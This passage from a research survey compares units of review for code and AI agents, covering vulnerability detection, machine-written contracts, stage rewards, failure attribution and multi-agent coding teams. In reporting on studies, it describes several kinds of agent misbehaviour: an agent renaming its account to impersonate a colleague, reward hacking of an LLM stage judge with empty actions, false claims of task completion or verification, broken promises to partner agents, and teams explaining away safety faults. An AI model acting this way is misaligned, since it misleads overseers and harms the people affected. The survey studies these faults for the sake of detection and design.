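If a function's own code is not enough to judge it, the function can remain the unit while the reviewer also sees related code. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Linux operating system. A function calls `devm_kasprintf` to get a piece of text and uses the result without checking that it exists. `devm_kasprintf` in turn calls a function that can return nothing if the computer runs out of memory. Small language models such as Qwen3-4B judged the first function safe when given only its code. When also given the code of the other two, the model could identify the missing check. A reviewer who already knew how `devm_kasprintf` behaves would not have needed its code, so background knowledge can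 sometimes substitute for seeing more code.

However, adding context can make verdicts less accurate on average. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, tested two small models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on three datasets. Half of the functions in each dataset were vulnerable, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They compared the models' accuracy when given only the function with their accuracy when also given its callers, the functions it called and the global variables it used. The added context lowered the accuracy of both models on all three datasets.

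The researchers then built a system called CPRVul, which selects context before using it. It works as follows:

1. A program finds the related functions and global variables.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, summarises how each one might affect security and scores its relevance.
3. The system keeps the most relevant items that fit in the space available.
4. A second language model, trained for this task, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict.

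The accuracy figures for UniXcoder and for the larger version of CPRVul were:

| Dataset | UniXcoder, function alone | UniXcoder, all context | CPRVul, selected context and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 56.65% | 54.22% | 67.78% |
| TitanVul | 63.68% | 62.87% | 73.76% |
| CleanVul | 58.24% | 55.22% | 64.94% |

Selecting context accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Removing the selection stage from CPRVul lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points, while removing the reasoning stage lowered it by 12.5 to 21.4 points, to about 52% on every dataset. Selected context did not help the small models, and UniXcoder's accuracy on PrimeVul fell from 56.65% to 55.26% when it was added. CPRVul used a 32-billion-parameter model, which is much larger than UniXcoder, so the two are hard to compare directly.

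The small models could read at most 1,024 tokens, so a 900-token function left only 124 for context. Models that can read whole files may lose less from irrelevant code. The pattern still resembles Akhter and colleagues' results for Twitter rumours, which also depended on selecting the evidence.

PrimeVul includes only vulnerabilities that programmers repaired by changing one function, so it leaves out many repairs that span several places. Context mattered even for these single-function repairs. For example, a function in the database program MariaDB always returned "true", and programmers changed it to return "true" only under a certain condition. Nothing in the old function looks dangerous, but it caused a crash because another part of the program used its result to decide how to rearrange a query.

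CPRVul's advantage over UniXcoder varied with the type of flaw. On PrimeVul, CPRVul was 79% accurate on flaws in permissions and access control, compared with 52% for UniXcoder. The researchers suggest this is because the relevant permission checks are often in other functions. On TitanVul, CPRVul was less accurate than UniXcoder, at 62% compared with 69%, on flaws where a program releases the same memory twice. Finding these requires working out the order of events along different paths through the program, which a list of related functions does not provide. Both results are rough because they come from only 48 and 29 functions.

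### Splitting changes for human reviewers

Human reviewers can usually open any file they need, so dividing their work into smaller units does not have to limit what they see. In 2019, Marco di Biase and colleagues published a controlled experiment with 28 software developers, a mix of professionals and graduate students. Some reviewed a large code change in one piece, while others reviewed the same change split into smaller ones, each with a coherent purpose.

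Developers who reviewed the divided change reported fewer false positives, but they did not find more of the actual defects or better understand the reasons for the change. They also looked for context more often, so the smaller units seem to have led them to explore more of the surrounding code.

With only 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the number of defects found. It also divided the change by purpose, which is close to what Stevens and colleagues called functional cohesion. Dividing the same change by file or number of lines could separate edits that make sense only together, and the reduction in false alarms might then disappear.

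## Functions checked against written contracts

A function that divides data into `num_splits` parts crashes if a caller passes it 0, and you can't tell from the function's code alone whether any caller does. A written contract lets you check the function and its calls separately. If the contract requires `num_splits` to be greater than 0, the function passes, because it only has to work when callers meet that requirement. Each call is then checked against the same requirement, and a call fails if the program takes `num_splits` from an untrusted file and passes it on without checking it.

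### Contracts for the impulse program

The same method exposes the mismatch in the impulse program. Let J again be the true impulse of the burn in newton-seconds:

```python
def burn_impulse():
    # guarantees: result = J / 4.45  (pound-force seconds)
    return 100

def velocity_change():
    # guarantees: result = J / 500  (metres per second)
    impulse = burn_impulse()
    mass = 500  # kilograms
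    return impulse / mass
```

Neither function requires anything of its callers. `burn_impulse` passes its check if 100 pound-force seconds is the right figure for the burn. To check `velocity_change`, the checker replaces the call to `burn_impulse` with that function's guarantee, so `impulse` equals J / 4.45 and `velocity_change` returns J / 2,225. The check fails because the contract for `velocity_change` guarantees J / 500.

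The unit is still a single function. The view has grown by one line, the guarantee of the function it calls.

The contracts also determine which function needs repair. Here it is `velocity_change`, because the contract for `burn_impulse` explicitly guarantees pound-force seconds. If the agreed interface required newton-seconds, as NASA's did, the guarantee of `burn_impulse` would be J. `burn_impulse` would then fail its check, because it returns 100 instead of 445, and `velocity_change` would pass unchanged.

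### Contracts written by language models

Writing contracts takes experts' time, so researchers have asked language models to do it. Many of these researchers use Dafny, a programming language in which each function can list what it `requires` and what it `ensures`. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that each function's code meets its contract. When a function calls other functions, the verifier relies on their contracts instead of their code.

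*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write contracts that fit together. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 400 programs of two to five functions. In 300 programs, the functions form a chain, each passing its output to the next. The other 100 follow 10 templates that connect the functions in more varied ways.

Xu and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper describes how they built the chains:

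1. They selected 1,847 Python functions from a collection of solutions to programming problems. Each had at least 10 lines, many decisions, one input and one output.
2. They joined functions into chains and discarded those with mismatched types or failed tests, which left 1,200 programs.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the programs into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections. The verifier accepted 564 of the results.
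4. They kept 300 of these programs and deleted the contracts.

The model under test had to restore the contracts so that the verifier would accept the program. Every program therefore had at least one solution.

On earlier benchmarks with single functions, models wrote well-formed Dafny more than 99% of the time, and the verifier accepted more than 58% of their output. The 2025 tests on DafnyCOMP chains covered 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best model succeeded on only 2% of programs, even though one success in eight attempts was enough, and most models scored below 1%. Syntax errors explain little of the drop, because every model wrote well-formed code for at least 86% of the programs within eight attempts.

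Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures from the 2025 tests into classes:

| Class | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification fragility | A contract was too weak or too strong for the functions around it | 39.2% |
| Implementation–proof misalignment | The contract or proof did not match the code | 21.7% |
| Reasoning instability | An argument about repeated steps broke down, for example because a condition did not survive each pass of a loop | 14.1% |
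| Other | Syntax errors, timeouts and the rest | 25.0% |

The project page for *Local Success Does Not Compose* illustrates specification fragility with `digitSum`, a function that adds up the digits of a number. Its full contract begins like this:

```dafny
method digitSum(n: int) returns (sum: int)
    requires n >= 0
    ensures sum >= 0
```

Suppose a model leaves out the last line and the next function in the chain requires a number that is at least 0. `digitSum` never returns a negative number, but the verifier doesn't use its code when checking the next call, so it rejects a correct program.

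Only specification fragility is clearly a problem of how functions fit together. The other classes could all occur in a program with one function, so the low scores do not measure cross-unit faults alone.

Some drop is also inevitable when several functions have to pass together. A model with an independent 58% chance of success on each function would succeed on all of them in about 20% of three-function programs and 7% of five-function programs. The observed 2% is lower still, but the functions were harder too. The typical chain needed seven loop conditions for its proof, while programs in DafnyBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, averaged two annotations.

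The tasks also differed, since DafnyBench leaves the contracts in place and removes hints inside the functions, whereas DafnyCOMP removes the contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the 13 models, reached 86% on DafnyBench with a system called *DafnyPro* (2026). Filling in a proof may be easier for a model than deciding what each function should guarantee.

### Contracts repaired after failed proofs

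ConVer, a tool for programs in the language C, works backwards from the property that the whole program should have. Pirzada, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CONVER*, start with an assertion in `main`, the function that runs first. A language model proposes contracts for the other functions that should be enough to prove this assertion. A verifier then makes two kinds of check:

- The system check replaces every function call with the function's contract and tests whether the assertion follows.
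- The function check tests whether each function's code meets its contract.

If a system check fails, the contracts guarantee too little, so the model strengthens them. The model weakens a contract when a function check fails, because the failure means that the contract requires more than the code delivers.

Suppose `main` calls `burn_impulse`, divides the result by 500 and asserts that the answer is 0.89. If the contract guarantees that `burn_impulse` returns 445, the system check passes, but the function fails its own check because it actually returns 100. If the model weakens the contract to allow 100, the function passes and the assertion fails. No contract can pass both checks, because the program is wrong. ConVer would stop without a verdict after at most ten rounds. It does the same when a program is correct but the model never finds suitable contracts, so a user cannot tell from this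 result alone whether the program is wrong.

Pirzada and colleagues tested ConVer with three models, Qwen3.5-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B:

| Programs | Number | Verified, from worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exercises, mostly under 100 lines | 45 | 82–96% |
| C versions of small event-driven programs | 17 | 82–88% |
| Programs with difficult loops or functions that call themselves | 11 | 55–64% |
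| Event-driven programs of about 2,000 to 4,300 lines | 24 | 46–62% |
| Routines for reading security certificates | 6 | 33–50% |

On the simple exercises, GPT-OSS 120B succeeded with 43 programs, 40 of them within one round of repair. With more detailed feedback about failed proofs, GPT-OSS 120B succeeded with two more programs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with two fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote contracts with syntax errors more often, and ConVer recorded those errors as if they were evidence about the program.

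Contracts also made long programs easier to check, because the verifier could examine one function at a time instead of following every path through the whole program. It verified 15 of the 24 longest programs with contracts from GPT-OSS 120B, compared with 10 without contracts, when it ran out of time on the other 14.

These success rates are far above those on DafnyCOMP, but ConVer's contracts need to support only one assertion, and most of the programs are short. If an assertion concerns the sign of a result, the contracts don't have to specify its size. The verifier also follows many loops only up to a fixed number of passes, so some of the proofs cover only runs within that limit.

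Some contracts stayed too strong. In each test configuration on the simple exercises, four or five programs passed the system check but failed a function check. For functions with many loops, the model kept writing contracts that the code could not satisfy.

### Summaries in ordinary language

Contracts can be written in ordinary language. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) presents NLForge, which looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs. A language model first summarises the functions that call no others, then the functions that call those, and so on. Each summary serves as a contract, describing what the function does to memory and what its callers must ensure, for example that a pointer does not refer to memory the program has already released. When the model examines a caller, it uses these summaries instead of the called functions' code.

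Li and Song compared this with giving the same model the whole program at once. The following totals come from adding up their results for about 2,500 test cases:

| Model | False alarms: whole program | False alarms: summaries | Missed faults: whole program | Missed faults: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 267 | 307 | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 106 | 277 | 218 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 490 | 364 | 65 | 113 |

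With summaries, no model improved on both missed faults and false alarms. The Claude and Qwen models missed fewer faults but raised more false alarms, while the Gemini model did the opposite. Part of the change may therefore come from how readily each model reports a fault, rather than from better reasoning about the code.

The effect of summaries also varied with the kind of program. On the Juliet tests, short artificial programs that each display a known type of flaw, false alarms fell from 153 to 96 for Claude and from 307 to 183 for Gemini, but rose from 63 to 137 for Qwen. Gemini's missed faults rose from 4 to 25. On a small group of programs with complicated control flow, many taken from real software, all three models missed fewer faults with summaries. Qwen's misses fell from 44 to 9, and its false alarms stayed at one.

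Li and Song warn that a condition missing from one summary can cause errors further up. This invented program shows how:

```c
void clear(int *p) { *p = 0; }

void reset(int *p) { clear(p); }

void start(void) {
    int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));
    reset(p);
    free(p);
}
```

`malloc` allocates memory and returns a null pointer if there is none left. Writing through a null pointer usually crashes the program, so `clear` should require that `p` is not null. `reset` passes `p` directly to `clear`, so it should have the same requirement. `start` violates this requirement because it never checks whether `malloc` returned null.

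If the summary of `clear` leaves out the requirement, the summary of `reset` will leave it out too, and `start` will appear to meet every condition. Each later judgement is reasonable given the summaries, but the fault goes undetected. In a large program, this omission could affect the judgement of every function that uses `clear`, directly or indirectly.

Leaving out a guarantee instead leads to false alarms, as with `digitSum`.

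A formal verifier would catch the missing requirement at `clear`, because it could not prove that writing through `p` is safe. NLForge also checks each body under its stated requirements, which gives the model another chance to notice the missing requirement, but it may miss it again. CPAchecker, a formal tool in the same competition, gave no wrong answers in Li and Song's comparison but left 247 cases undecided, while the language models answered every case.

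### Findings that depend on assumptions

Most existing code has no contracts. Risse and colleagues suggested that a detector could report the condition under which a function fails instead of calling it safe or vulnerable. Liu and Böhme's *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (October 2026) does this with a system called CREED. For each function, a language model lists what the code does and infers what the developer must have assumed. These assumptions are much like unwritten preconditions. The model then judges whether each one is reasonable and under what conditions it would fail.

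One example is a login function that returns the same error for an unknown email address and for a wrong password. The developer presumably assumed that an attacker could not tell the two cases apart. But the function runs a slow calculation on the password only if the address belongs to a user, so an attacker could find out who has an account by timing the replies.

Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 functions in 10 programming languages, all with recently disclosed vulnerabilities. CREED correctly explained 39 of the vulnerabilities. The same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained 34 when given time to reason and a general request to find vulnerabilities. CREED made 310 reports, about eight for each vulnerability it correctly explained, compared with about 11 for the general request.

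CREED was also run on the repaired version of each function to test whether it had detected the actual flaw. In 33 of the 50 pairs, it reported the flaw in the original but not in the repaired version. In six others, it reported the same flaw in both.

They also examined the first report for each function by hand. Of these 50 reports, 37 described real vulnerabilities, including 14 other than the ones under test. The other 13 were false alarms. In ten of them, CREED had identified the right condition for a failure, but a caller or a called function already prevented it. A second check could remove these ten false alarms by using the condition in each report to look for such protection.

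Risse and colleagues found that none of 151 vulnerabilities could be identified from the function alone, but their task differed from the one behind CREED's 39 out of 50. Risse and colleagues required enough information for a definite verdict, whereas Liu and Böhme accepted a correct explanation of how the function could fail. Liu and Böhme also kept only functions that contained the root cause, and most of their cases involved issues like permissions and input checks, not memory errors.

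### One property for 123 libraries

Contracts that describe exactly what a function should do are hard to write, but some useful properties are the same for almost any program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and had to patch some of them before it could complete the proofs.

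The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Each test enters the library through a small program called an entry point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points. They establish that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, of which a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction.

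The theorems leave a good deal outside:

- They do not establish that the output is right. A library could turn every photograph upside down and still satisfy them.
- They cover the parts of a library that the test programs use, in the way that those programs use them. Another program might call the same functions in a different order or with values the tests never pass.
- They apply to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A fault in the real hardware or in the model could still cause a crash.

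The impulse program would satisfy a theorem of this kind, because it exits normally after returning 0.2.

The project shows that models had become much better at writing proofs since the tests on DafnyCOMP. It is weaker evidence that they can now write good contracts, because the main property was simple and nearly the same for every library.

### Proofs of the wrong contract

A proof checker lets people use proofs from an unreliable author. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. But the faulty `velocity_change` would still pass if its contract guaranteed only that the result is at least 0.

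*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) measured how often contracts leave such gaps. It calls a contract strong if it allows exactly one result for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. "At least 0" is weak because it allows both 0.2 and 0.89.

Their tool produces evidence for either verdict:

- To show that a contract is weak, it alters the code until it finds a version that the verifier still accepts but that returns a different result for some input.
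- To show that a contract is strong, it calls the function twice with the same input and has Dafny prove, from the contract alone, that the two results must be equal.

In one example, a function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given limit. The contract guarantees only that the answer is at least 0. The tool replaced the whole function with a single line that sets the answer to 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with one rung at a height of 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462.

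Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 functions that Dafny had verified, from two benchmarks for testing AI-written code and contracts. Of these, 3,323 (85%) had weak contracts. Most came from *VeriEquivBench*, a benchmark by Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), who describe judging the quality of contracts as the bottleneck in this field. In that benchmark's single-function files, 70.2% of the contracts labelled strong were weak. People assigned the other benchmark's 218 labels and got 20 wrong, in 19 cases by calling a weak contract strong.

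These benchmarks are not a representative sample of contracts in use, so the 85% may not apply elsewhere. A weak contract is also not always a mistake. For example, a contract for a route finder can reasonably allow any of several equally short routes.

Experts write faulty contracts too. Silva and colleagues describe earlier research on IronFleet, a verified system in which several computers work together. The system was meant to carry out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this, so the verifier still accepted it after researchers disabled the code that prevented repeated requests. A later tool found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, each of which would have let incorrect code pass.

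Models sometimes change a contract that someone has given them. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models 303 C functions with a description of what each should do, either in ordinary language or in the notation of VeriFast, a verifier for C. The models had to add whatever VeriFast needed for a proof. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results. Fan and colleagues also read the output and found that the models had preserved the intended behaviour in about 92% of the contracts and 91% of the code.

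In the remaining cases, a successful proof could have been for a different task from the one the developer set. If the original contract was formal, the developer can prevent this by having a program check that the model didn't change it, but if it was in ordinary language, someone has to judge whether the formal version means the same thing.

A contract can also be strong but wrong. Suppose a model writes both `velocity_change` and a contract that guarantees a result of exactly 0.2. The contract would count as strong under Silva and colleagues' test because it allows only one result, and the code would pass. But a developer with a measured value of 0.89 could reject the contract without reading the code or the proof, because it rules out the right answer. To show that the contract "at least 0" is too weak, the developer would also need a wrong answer that it allows, such as 0.2.

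## Plans, stages and agent actions as units

An AI agent takes an action, such as clicking a button, running a command or sending a message, and looks at the result before choosing the next one. A long task can take hundreds of actions, so researchers also judge larger units. A stage is a series of actions that serve one subgoal, and a plan is the list of stages the agent intends to complete.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Suppose its plan had been to ask Alex, copy the repository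 and start the server. Different checks would then show different things:

| What the checker judges | What it receives | Faults that appear | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | The action and the state before and after it | A wrong tool, a bad argument or a click that missed | None, since the renaming and the message both went through |
| A stage | The actions for one subgoal and the conditions they should establish | A subgoal left unfinished although every action worked | The agent never learned where the repository was |
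| A plan | The request and the intended stages | A wrong goal or a missing stage | None, since the plan covers the request |
| An action against the plan | The action and the plan | A departure from a sound plan | The question went to someone other than Alex |

In the last row, the unit is still a single action, but the overseer also sees the plan. Sending a message to a colleague is ordinary, and the overseer can tell that the message went to the wrong person only from the plan or the request.

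### Conditions at the end of a stage

The conditions that a stage should establish work like the guarantees in a function's contract. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, use them to train agents that repair software and carry out other tasks through a command line. Their method has five steps:

1. The agent explores the task and writes a plan in ordinary language. For a software repair, the stages might be to explore the code, reproduce the fault, fix it, verify the fix and submit the change.
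2. The agent carries out the plan.
3. A language model translates the plan into Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. The translation lists what must hold when each stage begins and ends.
4. A language model assigns every action to a stage. It looks only at the action and its neighbours, so the length of the run does not matter.
5. Lean or Python code checks the end conditions that a program can decide. A language model judges the others, such as whether a change addresses the cause of the fault.

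Every action then receives a reward that depends on its stage and on the whole task:

| | Stage met its end conditions | Stage did not |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task failed | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The stage verdicts matter most when every attempt at a task fails. With outcome supervision, all the actions would receive −1, so training could not favour any of them. The new method compares actions from the same stage across attempts, so it can favour attempts that reproduced the fault over those that did not. If some but fewer than 75% of attempts succeed, the method uses only the outcome.

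A separate program penalises single actions that accomplish nothing, such as running the same command for the third time in a row. After 30 rounds of training with these penalties, a model with 9 billion parameters solved 56.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Without the penalties, it solved 49.4% and made 18.7% more tool calls. It had learned to use empty actions, such as printing a fixed piece of text, to get favourable verdicts from the language model that judged the stages. The stage verdicts were therefore easy to exploit without verdicts on a smaller unit, the single action.

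In another test, without any training, removing the plan lowered the model's score from 44.0% to 42.4%. The full method did better than training on outcomes alone, but it included the penalties as well as the stage rewards. Wang, Friedland and colleagues never removed just the stage rewards, so their experiments do not show how much those rewards contributed.

Lean can combine the conditions correctly, but language models write the conditions, divide up the run and judge many of the results. Another language model audited 1,200 runs and found mistakes in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the assignments of actions to stages and 4.8% of the stage verdicts. The researchers checked 180 of the auditing model's judgements and disagreed with one.

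Even correct verdicts on stages can miss a fault in the plan. In one task, the agent had to write text-replacement rules that turn a chess position into every position White could legally reach in one move. Wang, Friedland and colleagues tested the model at four points in its training:

| Rounds of training | Stages that met their end conditions | Final tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
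| 40 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| 80 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 120 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

After 80 rounds, the rules still let White castle while in check, which is illegal. The stage that dealt with castling passed because the plan required only that the path be empty and that White still have the right to castle. The only stage that failed was a preliminary check unrelated to the error, so someone looking there for the cause would not have found it.

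### Actions grouped by subgoal

A plan written in advance is not always available, and an agent may reach its goal by a route the plan did not include. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a finished run according to what the agent was trying to do. The agents in the paper operate a computer by clicking and typing. The next screen usually shows whether a click worked, but whether the click was useful may not be clear until several actions later.

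1. A language model reads the task and the agent's written comments, and splits the run into consecutive groups of actions with a shared subgoal.
2. For each group, the model notes what the task requires at that point, including any exact values or formats.
3. It judges every action twice, once for whether the action worked and once for whether it helped the subgoal. It sees the screenshots and the later actions in the group. A fixed table turns the two judgements into a score from 0 to 1.
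4. It scores each group in the same way, for whether the agent achieved the subgoal and whether the subgoal helped the task.
5. It reconsiders the group scores after seeing all the groups.

The final reward combines both levels:

action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

An action that scores 0.8 keeps that score if its group scores 1, but its reward falls to 0.37 if the group scores 0.4. An action that worked perfectly but did harm scores 0 whatever its group achieved.

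In one run, an agent had to turn on the "Do Not Track" setting in the Chrome browser. It never found the setting but declared the task done. The new method rated opening the privacy settings as useful and gave the final declaration a score of 0.

Shang and colleagues tested variations of the method on CUARewardBench, in which people labelled important actions as good or bad:

| Variation | Good actions accepted | Bad actions rejected | Overall accuracy |
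|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by subgoal, both levels | 88.5% | 73.2% | 81.2% |
| The whole run as one group | 98.4% | 50.0% | 75.4% |
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 97.3% | 47.0% | 73.4% |
| Action scores only | 95.6% | 54.9% | 76.3% |
| Group scores only | 92.3% | 51.2% | 72.8% |

The full method was better because it rejected many more bad actions, although it also rejected more good ones. It may have outperformed action scores alone partly because it was stricter, since the group score can only lower an action's reward and the full method accepted only actions whose reward reached a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Strictness would not explain its advantage over fixed windows or a single group, where the position of the boundaries made the difference.

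The benefit was less clear when they used the rewards to train an agent. On tasks in the presentation program LibreOffice Impress, the average success rate over three evaluations was 43.3% with subgoal groups, 41.6% with one group and 38.1% with fixed windows. The results for subgoal groups varied by about five percentage points between evaluations, so their lead over one group could be due to chance.

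Dividing the run better also could not give the judging model knowledge it lacked. Of the 65 mistakes Shang and colleagues examined, 27 occurred because the model did not know the application well enough. For example, it might not know which menu contained a setting. In another 11, the model gave a group of actions too much credit, as when the actions resized one layer of an image but the task was to resize the whole image.

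The groups come from what the agent did, so a subgoal it never attempted has no group. A plan written beforehand could reveal the missing subgoal.

### Finding the decisive error in a long run

When a run fails, developers want to know which action caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for identifying that action. It contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems on questions that require research. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of these runs, each at most 10 steps long. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and can exceed 100 steps.

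The benchmark defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, if the agents had then acted correctly. When a run has several, the earliest one counts. Three experts needed about 84 hours in total to find these errors, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and step responsible. The table shows its accuracy when it also had the correct answer to the original question:

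| View | Right agent, short / long runs | Right step, short / long runs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log at once | 54.3% / 55.2% | 12.5% / 5.3% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 35.2% / 34.5% | 25.5% / 7.0% |
| Random guess | 29.1% / 12.0% | 19.1% / 4.2% |

The model was better at identifying the agent when it read the whole log, and better at identifying the exact step when it read step by step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models struggle to pick out one detail from a long text. On the longest runs, every method's accuracy in identifying the step was close to zero.

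Newer models do much better but are still unreliable. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on part of the same benchmark. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The test was small, so each long run counted for 3.6 percentage points.

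Some of the long runs are also poor tests. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the one in charge, so a method that correctly identified the stoppage as the cause would lose marks.

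Other benchmarks create failures by inserting an error at a known step, which avoids the work of labelling. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that this can make the error too easy to find. In one set of 311 runs, a simple classifier that read each step separately found every inserted error, whereas GPT-4.1 found 58.8% when given the whole run. The classifier had learned to recognise the wording of altered steps.

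On a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with mistakes that agents made by themselves, the two approaches each found 50.3% of the errors, but not the same ones:

| Checker | What it sees | Inserted errors found | Natural errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | The current turn | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | All turns so far | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The earlier turns seem to matter a lot for natural errors, but seeing them may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4.1 is also a far more capable checker than a program that counts words. A high score on natural errors also doesn't prove that a checker understands them. In a separate collection of 320 natural failures, a classifier found 63.1% of the faulty turns from features such as their position and length, without reading their content. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore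 recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content, such as always blaming the last step.

The fault that makes a run fail may originate before the step labelled as the decisive error. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude trace the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from the Who&When benchmark. Half of the faults entered within roughly the first fifth of the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the fault originated before the labelled step, usually because the plan or an early list of facts already contained a wrong assumption. An agent that later acts on such an assumption may be following its plan correctly. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so returning the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated the fault.

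In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In one case, an agent responsible for verification noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. A checker with the full log would have had enough evidence to object. No person has systematically checked Claude's annotations, although the step it marked as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs.

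### Separate contributions that fail together

When agents divide up work, each agent's contribution is another kind of unit. Suppose one agent renames a function while another adds a call to it under the old name. The two edits affect different lines, so they merge without a conflict, and each version passes its own tests. The combined program fails when it reaches the new call.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often pairs of agents avoid such problems. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source code libraries. Each agent receives one feature to add and cannot see the other's instructions. The agents work on separate copies of the code but can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

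The researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so the two features are always compatible. Even so, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Agreeing on who edits which lines is apparently easier than agreeing on what the code should do. Some agents sent vague messages or ignored questions. Others broke explicit promises or made claims about their code that their partner could not verify.

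The results do not show how many of the failed contributions were acceptable alone, because an agent could also have failed at its own feature. Running each agent's tests both before and after the merge would separate the two cases. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

### Responsibility for the whole

Faults in combined work can also persist because no agent considers them its job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. In each team, a manager divided the task into eight parts, and eight coders completed one part each. All of them could read the whole project.

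One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. At $4,000 each, those treatments alone would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,080. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught, so it mainly reflected which goal the agents put first.

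The team's safety score was lower than the single agent's by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. The coders were less likely than a single agent to test the combined program for safety problems. When they noticed one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's concern. Developers often want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but here that meant no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

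The researchers tried several changes to the teams:

| Change | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| A reviewer must approve each coder's work | Did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system |
| Every coder is responsible for the safety of the whole system | Did not reliably close the gap |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not reliably close the gap |
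| All agents share a group chat | Helped partly with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work | Small and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder is the safety lead and may change any file | Worked with three of the five models |
| A safety lead and a safety specification together | Matched single agents with all five models |

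The reviewers with safety instructions were meant to judge each contribution by its effect on the whole system, but their unit of review was still one coder's work. The safety lead had to judge the combined program and could repair it. The gap remained when every coder had a similar duty, which suggests that giving the duty to one particular agent mattered.

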